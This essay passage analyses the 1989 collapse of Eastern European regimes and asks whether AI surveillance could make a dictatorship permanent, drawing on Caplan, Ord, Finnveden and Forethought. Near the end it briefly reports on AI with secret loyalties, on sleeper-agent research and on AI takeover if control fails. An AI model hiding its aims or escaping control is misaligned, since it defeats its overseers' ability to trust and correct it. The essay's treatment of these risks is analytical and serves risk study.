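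That afternoon Kurt Masur, the conductor of the city's orchestra, called three local party officials, a church official and a writer to his home. By 4:30 they had prepared a statement that promised dialogue and asked for calm, the Los Angeles Times (1989) reported. The local radio station broadcast it and churches read it out. Activists also handed out 30,000 leaflets asking both sides to avoid violence.

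About 70,000 people marched in Leipzig, almost nine for every member of the security forces. The police chief suggested a retreat. According to Runde Ecke Leipzig, nobody could reach Erich Honecker by telephone, so the acting head of the local party cancelled the order to break up the march on his own authority. The forces withdrew at 6:35 p.m. Krenz's supporters later gave him some of the credit, but his role is disputed.

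DW suggests that the police had expected a violent crowd and did not know what to do with a peaceful one. If so, the churches did more than provide a meeting place, because the appeals for calm probably helped keep the marchers peaceful. The police already knew the time and place of the march. A better forecast of its size might have led the party to bring in more troops, or to give up sooner.

Protests then spread across the country. The Stasi counted 140,000 people at 24 demonstrations in the week of 16–22 October and 540,000 at 145 demonstrations the following week (Hans-Hermann Hertle, in *The Fall of the Wall*). The average demonstration shrank from about 5,800 people to 3,700, so the movement was growing mainly by reaching new places.

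Protestant pastors helped protests spread from town to town. In *Networks of Dissent*, Buggle, Deter and Lange (2025) collected the career records of more than 1,600 pastors and worked out which towns had pastors who knew each other from earlier jobs or studies. When one town protested, a connected town became up to 4.9 percentage points more likely to protest the following week. Because protests were rare, this was an increase of more than 60 percent in the chance of a protest, according to the Berlin School of Economics' *How Did a Group of Pastors Help Bring Down a Dictatorship?*.

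Pastors might have chosen to live in rebellious towns, so the researchers ran a separate test using only connections from first jobs, which the church usually assigned. They also looked at pastors who had worked or studied in the same place but missed each other by a few years. These near-connections did not have the same effect.

Berliner Zeitung's *Peaceful Revolution* (2025) reports that researchers estimate there would have been 380 protests instead of 566 without the network of pastors. This is good evidence that an independent institution made the revolution larger, and the network made a difference even where the Stasi had many informers. The estimate doesn't show whether 380 protests would have been enough. The researchers mapped the network from career records, so a police force with AI could do so too, but it would then have to be willing to act against hundreds of pastors.

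### Soviet troops and Western loans

In June 1953 about 500,000 East Germans took part in a revolt, more than marched in Leipzig on any Monday in 1989. Soviet tanks crushed it. Soviet-led armies did the same in Hungary in 1956 and Czechoslovakia in 1968. Large protests had therefore happened before, and the most obvious difference in 1989 was that the Soviet army stayed in its barracks.

Mikhail Gorbachev began to back away from armed intervention in November 1986, when he told allied leaders that each party was responsible to its own people. In July 1989 the Soviet Union officially gave up the Brezhnev Doctrine, under which it had claimed the right to intervene when communist rule was in danger. This change in Soviet policy explains better than any local cause why so many regimes fell within months of each other. But it doesn't explain why they failed to defend themselves with their own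 forces. East Germany had a large army and police force, and Poland's government had used Polish troops to impose martial law in 1981.

Debt gave the rulers another reason to hesitate. On 30 October 1989 East Germany's chief planner, Gerhard Schürer, and four colleagues sent the party leadership a secret report, *Analyse der ökonomischen Lage der DDR mit Schlußfolgerungen* (Schürer, Beil and colleagues, 1989). It put the debt to the West at 49 billion West German marks, up from 2 billion in 1970. Planned hard-currency income for 1989 would cover only about 35 percent of hard-currency spending. Just stopping the debt from growing in 1990 would require people to consume 25 to 30 percent less. Later estimates of the net debt are much lower, partly because the planners left out hidden reserves, but the leaders had to act on the figures they had.

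Two days later Krenz, who had replaced Honecker, took the figures to Moscow. The Wilson Center Digital Archive's *Memorandum of Conversation* (1989) shows that Gorbachev was astonished. Hertle reports that he also made clear the Soviet Union could not pay. That left West Germany, whose government wanted the party to give up its monopoly on power and hold free elections in return for more aid. Shooting protesters would have ended any hope of that aid.

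The timing weakens this explanation for Leipzig. Krenz told Gorbachev that the Politburo had never discussed such an analysis before 31 October, three weeks after the police withdrew. Schürer had warned a small circle in May that the country would be insolvent by 1991, but there is no sign that the officials in Leipzig were thinking about loans when they let the march pass.

Debt did more damage to East Germany indirectly, through Hungary. On 10 September Hungary opened its border with Austria to East Germans, after a secret agreement with West Germany that included 500 million marks of credit. Tens of thousands left. The Stasi could watch people who applied to leave, but it could not close Hungary's border. Hertle considers the exodus a necessary condition for the new opposition groups and the mass protests, because it exposed the East German government's weakness.

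The Wall opened partly by accident. On 9 November the party spokesman, Günter Schabowski, announced new travel rules that he had not read properly. Officials had planned to release them the next morning, but he said they applied immediately. Crowds went to the crossings, where the guards had no instructions. At 11:30 p.m. the officers at Bornholmer Strasse stopped checking papers and let everyone through.

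### A bank run on the ruling party

The historians Stephen Kotkin and Jan Gross argue in *Uncivil Society* that the dissidents' admirers are wrong to credit them with the fall of the regimes. Outside Poland, organised opposition hardly existed. At the start of 1989 the Czechoslovak security service counted at most 500 active dissidents, with a core of about 60. In November some 200,000 people filled Wenceslas Square in Prague, and about a million later joined a general strike. Kotkin and Gross say that dissidents neither led nor inspired these crowds.

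In one view, the officials, officers and managers who ran the state were the people who were really organised. With their families, they made up perhaps 5 to 7 percent of the population. They borrowed money from the West, promoted obedient subordinates over able ones and punished honest reporting. They had banned every ordinary outlet for complaint, so a strike, a cancelled play or a rise in meat prices could turn into a crisis for the whole system. Wiretapping was so common that many officials hesitated to socialise with one another. Watching the elite may have protected leaders from plots, but it probably also made their mistakes harder to correct.

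Kotkin and Gross compare the fall of the communist regimes to a bank run. A bank can pay a few depositors but not all of them at once, so it fails when enough people expect it to fail. Their explanation is close to Kuran's and does not require a large opposition.

Their case is strong against the idea that a few hundred intellectuals overthrew communism, but weaker against the idea that churches mattered, because an institution can contribute to a revolution without planning it or calling itself an opposition. New Forum may have played little part in the East German revolution, as they say, but the Leipzig marches started from church services, and pastors helped the protests spread to other towns.

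### Poland's Round Table and Romania's crowds

Poland had a large opposition, which hardly needed mass protests in 1989. After the strikes of 1988, the government invited Solidarity to talks, with Church representatives present. The Round Table opened on 6 February 1989 and ended on 5 April with an agreement that Solidarity would become legal again and could compete for 35 percent of the seats in the lower house and all 100 seats in a new Senate. In June it won every lower-house seat open to it and 99 in the Senate. By September Tadeusz Mazowiecki, who had advised the Gdańsk strikers in 1980, was leading a government.

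Kotkin and Gross point out that the regime had to start these talks, and it did so because it wanted somebody to share responsibility for painful economic reforms. Only Solidarity had enough public trust to be useful. In Hungary, reformers inside the party also wanted to negotiate, but the opposition was so small that they had to help strengthen it first. So a party that has decided to give up power can do so without an opposition as strong as Solidarity. A strong independent institution probably makes it easier for the party to decide to give up power, and harder for it to control the result.

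Poland also set an example for the rest of the bloc. The Nation's *History Didn't Bring Down the Berlin Wall—Activists Did* argues that the East German protests drew energy from a revolt across the region, including Solidarity's strikes and election victory. The article gives the union too much credit for the strikes of 1988, but the election did test Gorbachev's promise. When a non-communist took office in Warsaw and no Soviet tanks arrived, people elsewhere had less reason to fear that tanks would be sent against them. Solidarity may therefore have helped to bring down governments in countries that had nothing like it.

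Romania had hardly any organised opposition and no negotiations. In December 1989 parishioners in Timișoara gathered to stop the eviction of their Reformed pastor, László Tőkés, and other residents joined them. Security forces opened fire, but the protests spread to Bucharest. On 22 December the army changed sides and Nicolae Ceaușescu fled by helicopter. The official death toll is 1,104, and most of the deaths came after he fled.

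Debt and Soviet policy explain the fall of Romania's regime less well than East Germany's. Ceaușescu had paid off nearly all the foreign debt by spring 1989, which caused severe shortages of food and heating, and he did not rely on Soviet troops. His fall fits the bank-run account better, although the first people to gather were members of a church.

### Beijing, June 1989

On 4 June 1989, the day Poles voted, Chinese troops finished clearing Tiananmen Square. On some days in May, the Beijing protests drew up to a million people, several times as many as in Leipzig. When the army first tried to enter the city, residents blocked its trucks. On the night of 3–4 June, the army returned with tanks and fired on the crowds, killing at least several hundred people and possibly thousands.

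A protest cascade had already happened in Beijing, and it failed because enough soldiers obeyed orders. One general, Xu Qinxian, refused to lead his troops into the city and went to prison, but other commanders carried out the order. China's leaders, unlike East Germany's, had also never relied on Soviet troops to stay in power and did not need a loan from a government that was demanding free elections.

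The independent student and worker organisations in Beijing in 1989 were only weeks old. Older organisations probably could not have stopped the tanks either, since Solidarity's ten million members did not prevent martial law in 1981. But Solidarity still existed when the Polish government was ready to talk seven years later, while what remained of the Beijing groups was in prison or exile. A lasting institution may therefore matter most after a defeat, because people can return to it when the rulers weaken.

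### What better surveillance could have changed

Independent institutions contributed most in Poland, where they shaped both the timing and the terms of the handover of power. In East Germany, the churches made the protests larger, faster and probably more peaceful, but the protests might well have failed if Soviet troops had intervened as they did in 1953. In Hungary, the ruling party itself brought about much of the change. The table assumes that the police in 1989 knew much more than they actually did, but that the rulers were no more willing to use force.

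| Cause | Where it mattered most | Would better surveillance have changed it? |
|---|---|---|
| Soviet refusal to intervene | East Germany, Poland, Hungary, Czechoslovakia | No. Moscow made the decision. |
| Foreign debt and economic failure | East Germany, Poland, Hungary | No. Watching citizens would not have paid the debt. |
| Hungary's open border | East Germany | Slightly. Police could have stopped more people before they left for Hungary. |
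| Loss of will among the rulers | Hungary, Poland | Perhaps. Hardliners could have found and removed reformers earlier. |
| Independent institutions | Poland, East Germany | Perhaps. Police could have recruited or isolated more members, but they already knew most of the leaders. |
| Protest cascades | East Germany, Czechoslovakia, Romania | Possibly at the start, by removing first movers. Very little once hundreds of thousands were marching. |
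| Forces that held back or changed sides | East Germany, Romania | Partly. Leaders could have replaced doubtful commanders, but human soldiers could still refuse to fire. |

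## Whether AI surveillance could make a regime permanent

To last for centuries, a regime would have to survive debts, foreign pressure and changes of leader as well as keep dissidents apart. Years before police had language models, the economist Bryan Caplan examined whether a regime could last that long and concluded that surveillance mattered fairly little.

### Why Caplan feared successors more than dissidents

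In "The totalitarian threat", a chapter of Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), Caplan asks whether totalitarian regimes were short-lived by nature or by accident. He uses "totalitarian" for governments that try to remake human nature, such as those of Stalin, Hitler and Mao. He calls less ambitious dictatorships authoritarian, and notes that these have often lasted a long time.

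Caplan leans towards the view that totalitarian regimes ended by accident. Hitler lost power only through military defeat. Stalin and Mao ruled until they died, and their rule was secure even while millions starved. Change came from their successors. Khrushchev released most of Stalin's slave labourers, Deng Xiaoping turned China towards markets, and Gorbachev lost control of his reforms. Caplan thinks the Soviet Union could have avoided its collapse under Gorbachev if the Politburo had considered only hardliners for the top job. He went further on the economics website Econlib (2009), writing that strict internal security and nuclear weapons could have kept communism going forever.

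Caplan argues that better surveillance helps the police catch dissidents but does little to prolong the regime. After Stalin, the Soviet Union kept people afraid by jailing a few thousand a year. The bigger danger to the regime was a sceptic inside the party who hid his doubts until he reached the top. Senior officials were especially likely to develop such doubts, because they could see that people in freer countries were richer and happier. A regime could cut itself off, as North Korea and communist Albania did, but it would then learn little from the rest of the world and might fall so far behind that its rivals could remove it. Caplan thinks the surest way out of this dilemma would be a world with no free countries left.

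His account fits much of the evidence from Eastern Europe, including the Stasi's detailed knowledge of an opposition that the party would not let it crush. But it rests on very few cases, and Caplan himself counts the collapse of the Soviet bloc as basically one data point. He also had in mind devices like the two-way television in George Orwell's novel *1984*. Software could search 30 years of an official's messages for private doubts. It might still have missed Gorbachev, who may have formed many of his later views only after his colleagues promoted him.

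### From a long-lived regime to lock-in

In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord treats a permanent dictatorship as a possible existential catastrophe even if it kills nobody, because he defines such a catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. He describes lock-in as a state in which key aspects of a civilisation's future are "almost impossible to change".

*AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2022) points out that this definition requires saying who is unable to make the change. If a dictator builds machines that don't want anything to change, it is unclear whether the machines count as unable or merely unwilling. The paper therefore defines lock-in by how uncertain the future is. Before lock-in, several long-run outcomes are possible, and afterwards only a few have any real chance.

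They then ask whether an institution could keep the same goals for millions of years. They assume artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which they mean AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular person. Their argument has four steps:

- **Storing the goals.** Computers can keep many copies of the same data and correct errors by majority vote. If each copy of a digit has a 1 percent chance of being wrong, independently of the others, the majority of three copies is wrong about 0.03 percent of the time and the majority of five about 0.001 percent.
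- **Interpreting them.** Written rules leave room for dispute, as readers of the Bible know. A founder could instead leave behind an AI that had learned his wishes in great detail and could judge new cases.
- **Preventing drift.** An AI that keeps learning might slowly change its values. For important decisions, the institution could start a fresh copy of the original AI, or ask several copies and follow the majority.
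- **Surviving attack.** An institution with far more loyal AI systems than there were people could watch anyone who might threaten it, and rebuild itself from copies stored around the world.

Finnveden and colleagues consider storage and defence the most solid parts of this argument. They are less sure that drift can be prevented, because they know of no convincing objection but cannot rule out every way an AI's values might change. They are most confident about a civilisation that stays on Earth for millions of years, since it could accept complete stagnation.

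They claim that this would be feasible but say little about how likely it is. The institution would also need to start with uncontested military and economic power, or with the agreement of most of the world's powers. A party-state with strong rivals meets neither condition, even if its surveillance is good.

### How long is permanent?

Suppose a regime has the same 2 percent chance of falling every year. Its chance of surviving is 98 percent for one year and about 96 percent for two. That chance drops to half after about 34 years, which is the regime's median life.

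| Chance of falling each year | Median life | Chance of lasting 100 years | Chance of lasting 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 34 years | 13% | About 1 in 600 million |
| 0.2% | 346 years | 82% | 13.5% |
| 0.02% | About 3,500 years | 98% | 82% |

If AI cut the regime's yearly risk of falling from 2 to 0.2 percent, the regime would probably outlast everyone born under it, and their grandchildren too. That would be terrible, but far from permanent. The yearly risk would have to be about one in 1.4 million for the regime to have an even chance of lasting a million years.

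Removing a single danger prolongs a regime's life less than one might expect. Suppose that revolt, mutiny, a failed succession and foreign defeat each have a 0.5 percent chance of ending the regime in any year. If AI eliminated only the danger of revolt, the regime's median life would rise from 34 years to 46. If AI eliminated all the dangers except one, the median would rise to 138 years, and the regime would have less than a 1 percent chance of lasting a thousand. In reality, though, the dangers are linked. The crowds of 1989 won partly because soldiers and police held back, so a regime that eliminated the danger of either revolt or mutiny would also have reduced the other.

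The yearly risk could also fall over time. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that rulers might first secure their power for a few decades and use that time to secure it further. Suppose the risk starts at 2 percent a year and halves every 25 years. The regime then has a 40 percent chance of falling in its first 25 years and about a 37 percent chance of never falling. A regime can be permanent only if its yearly risk keeps shrinking towards zero. In this example, if the regime ever falls, it will probably fall in the first 50 years.

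### What AI would have to do

Stephen Clare's *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, published by 80,000 Hours, a charity that advises people on careers that do good, names three forces that have ended totalitarian regimes: outside rivals, internal resistance and succession. A ruler can face two rather different kinds of internal resistance, because citizens can organise and the people who carry out his orders can refuse.

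| Route to collapse | What AI would need to do | What surveillance alone could do |
|---|---|---|
| Citizens organise | Find organisers early and keep others from joining them | A great deal |
| Soldiers, officials or workers refuse | Do their jobs | Identify doubters, but not replace them |
| A successor changes course | Choose reliable successors or rule in their place | Screen candidates for current doubts |
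| Foreign rivals win | Match or overpower them | Very little |

#### Organising

Finnveden and colleagues estimated the cost of giving every person a full-time AI minder as capable as a human. In 2022, renting enough computing power to match a human brain cost about $10 an hour. At that price, a minder would cost about $88,000 a year, or $1.4 trillion for a country of 16 million people. Computing has historically become between 6 and 300 times cheaper each decade, and a hundredfold fall would reduce the total to $14 billion. No regime would need anything so thorough, since software that reads everyone's conversations is already far cheaper. Of the four problems, AI is closest to solving this one, although the police would still sometimes suspect the wrong people.

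#### Refusal

Forethought's paper on AI-enabled coups, by Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, extends its argument about strikers to soldiers and officials. A ruler could replace them with machines that obeyed only him, and later replace the allies who helped him take power. He might not have to automate the whole army, because past coups have succeeded with a few battalions that kept other units from intervening. The local party official who called off the forces in Leipzig on 9 October 1989 could not have done so if they had been machines that took orders only from Berlin.

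AI systems can also be trained to refuse orders. Forethought recommends that they follow the law and that no single person control enough military AI to stage a coup. These rules would help most in a democracy. In a party-state, the party writes the laws and controls the judges, so an AI system that followed the law would mostly do what the party wanted.

AI will probably replace officials more easily than soldiers. Language models already write briefings for Chinese police and security offices, but no robot can yet do everything a soldier does. So for some time a regime might, like East Germany in 1989, watch its people extremely well and still depend on conscripts to face a crowd.

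#### Succession

Some rulers have hoped to avoid the problem by extending their lives. Clare mentions that North Korea's founder, Kim Il-sung, received blood transfusions from young Koreans to try to live longer. Caplan considers life extension a serious danger, since Stalin and Mao faced no real internal threat while they lived. But Finnveden and colleagues cite the researcher Anders Sandberg's analysis, which found that the average dictator would stay in power only about four years longer if people did not age. Presumably most dictators lose power in other ways before old age kills them, so life extension would matter more for a ruler who had already dealt with those other threats.

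A ruler could also leave an AI in control of the army and the police after his death, with instructions to keep everything as it was. This would avoid the risk of a reforming successor like Gorbachev, but whether it could happen depends little on surveillance. The ruler would have to build a machine that could govern without him and trust it not to take over while he was alive. His colleagues and children would also have to accept that they would never inherit power.

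#### Rivals

A state with much stronger AI than everyone else might conquer its rivals or threaten them into obedience. Caplan doubted in 2008 that any country could keep a technological breakthrough to itself for long enough to do this. Forethought is more worried, because AI that does AI research could speed up progress enough to turn a lead of a few months into an enormous gap. Much therefore depends on whether the leader pulls ahead faster than its methods leak to others.

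A regime may not need to dominate other countries to become permanent, though. Clare lists the possibility that one large country entrenches its rulers with technology it bought, copied or stole. Caplan argues in his chapter that freer neighbours would eventually overwhelm such a country, but his remark on Econlib about nuclear weapons suggests otherwise. The Kim family has ruled North Korea since 1948 next to a far richer South Korea. Nuclear weapons can deter an invasion of a country that is decades behind, but they don't stop its officials from noticing how far behind it is.

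AI surveillance could therefore help a regime last much longer, but it could not make the regime permanent by itself. Permanence would also require machines that could replace people in almost every important job, a reliable successor, and rivals too weak or too frightened to interfere.

### How likely is stable totalitarianism?

Caplan estimated a 5 percent chance that a totalitarian world government will arise within the next thousand years and last for at least another thousand. His estimate falls to 0.1 percent if the number of countries does not decrease and rises to 25 percent if only one country is left. Genetic screening for personality changes it much less. If screening becomes cheap and accurate, the chance is 3 percent if parents decide how to use it and 10 percent if governments regulate it heavily.

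Clare's rough calculation covers about the next century:

- There is a 25 percent chance that technology makes permanent rule possible.
- If so, there is a 25 percent chance that somebody tries it.
- If somebody tries, there is a 5 percent chance that they gain a decisive advantage over their rivals and succeed.

Multiplying these gives about 0.3 percent. Clare's estimate looks far lower than Caplan's, but it covers a much shorter period. If the same chance applied in each of the next ten centuries, the total would be about 3 percent.

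Both estimates rest on little data, and small changes to the inputs make a large difference. Doubling each of Clare's three numbers raises the result to 2.5 percent. His last step also seems to leave out a regime that becomes permanent in one country without gaining an advantage over others, so his figure may be too low for that case. He made the last number small partly because he expects the rest of the world to resist, so the estimate is not a reason to stop resisting.

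### Private experiments and moral change

Surveillance might also prolong a regime by preventing people from developing alternatives to it. Schneier on Security's *AI Surveillance Is Being Supercharged*, an essay from July 2026, makes this argument about societies in general. Its examples are same-sex relationships and marijuana, which were once illegal and which many people considered immoral. Opinion changed before the law did, but first a counterculture had to break the rules and show others that nothing terrible happened. The essay concludes that if AI catches every violation, people will stop experimenting and social progress will become impossible.

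The essay gives the example of Lao Duan, a Chinese man whom the authorities had blacklisted over unpaid loans. When he visited Beijing, cameras recognised him at a major intersection, and a large electronic billboard showed his face, name and identity number with a message that he was untrustworthy. People who expect such exposure have good reason not to try anything unusual.

Surveillance could plausibly stop new opposition from forming, as well as suppress known opponents. If the police had caught Czechoslovakia's nonconformist rock musicians at their first rehearsal, Václav Benda might have had less to build his parallel polis on.

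But "impossible" is too strong. Gay people continued to form relationships in countries that imprisoned them for it, and the Czech musicians kept playing after the police arrested some of them. People can also learn about other ways of living from abroad, as East Germans did from West German television. And reform sometimes comes from the top, as it did under Deng and Gorbachev. The essay gives examples but doesn't measure how much private freedom moral change needs. The danger is greatest if every country watches its people in the same way, because then nobody can learn from a freer neighbour.

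### Could rulers trust their own tools?

Whoever runs a system that watches everyone could learn about a minister's affairs, debts and private doubts, and perhaps the ruler's as well. Soviet leaders knew this danger. A few months after Stalin died, they arrested his former secret police chief, Lavrentiy Beria, partly because they feared what he could do to them, and later had him shot.

Such struggles can remove a ruler without ending the regime. The party survived Beria's fall and Khrushchev's removal by his colleagues in 1964. Finnveden and colleagues note that a coup can make a regime more stable if it stops a leader who wants change. Fights within the elite are therefore a better argument against permanent rule by one person than against permanent rule by a party. They can still give reformers a chance to take power, as Deng did after Mao's death.

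A ruler might also lose control of the AI. Forethought warns that developers could build systems with secret loyalties, which would seem obedient until someone else gave the signal. Researchers have already trained simple "sleeper agents" that hide their aims like this. If most military systems shared the same software, a hacker could take over many of them at once. Dictators face these dangers as much as democracies do, and perhaps more, since their officials have reason to hide bad news about a system the leader likes.

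The legal scholar Veitch (2025), in *Algorithmic A-Legality*, goes further and argues that AI is becoming a form of power that no state can hold to account, and that authoritarian states are just as vulnerable to it as democratic ones. His argument is theoretical and hard to reconcile with evidence that AI is already useful to security services. It is more convincing as a warning about systems much more independent than the ones these services now use.

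A cautious ruler could use AI only for advice and keep people in charge of the weapons, but those people could still refuse to shoot. If he replaces them with machines, he has to trust the machines and whoever built them. Better methods for controlling AI would make the machines more trustworthy, so AI safety research could also make AI safer for dictators to use. If control failed, people might not be freed either. Finnveden and colleagues expect that if people kept building more capable AI without learning to control it, the machines would probably end up ruling.

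### Stagnation and citizens with AI

Closed societies may fall behind. An essay from AEI, an American think tank, argues that authoritarian systems try to predict threats perfectly, while democracies are better at adapting to surprises. Its example is the mRNA Covid vaccines, which private companies developed in competitive markets. This is only one case, and governments paid for much of the research and ordered doses in advance. Caplan points out that totalitarian methods can work very well when the goal is clear, as when Stalin directed the whole Soviet economy toward building an atomic bomb.

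AI could weaken the link between freedom and innovation. Scientists are hard to control because they need to read widely and argue with one another, but a ruler could have AI systems do this in a closed laboratory instead. Stagnation endangers a regime mainly when its rivals are advancing. A world government would have no rivals, so it could stagnate for centuries without being overtaken, which is why Caplan fears one so much.

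Citizens will have AI too. Caplan concedes that fax machines and photocopiers helped people behind the Iron Curtain organise and learn about the outside world. A model on a private laptop could translate foreign news, explain how to use encryption or help a small group produce a journal. The programmer Vitalik Buterin proposes speeding up work on technologies that protect people more than they help attackers, such as better cybersecurity and privacy tools. Clare is unsure how well this would work, since a dictatorship could also use good cybersecurity to protect its own systems.

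The state would gain more from AI than dissidents would. AI can help a dissident write a leaflet, but it cannot stop the police from arresting her. The state would also have far more computers, and it could require people to register their AI models, as Romania did with typewriters.
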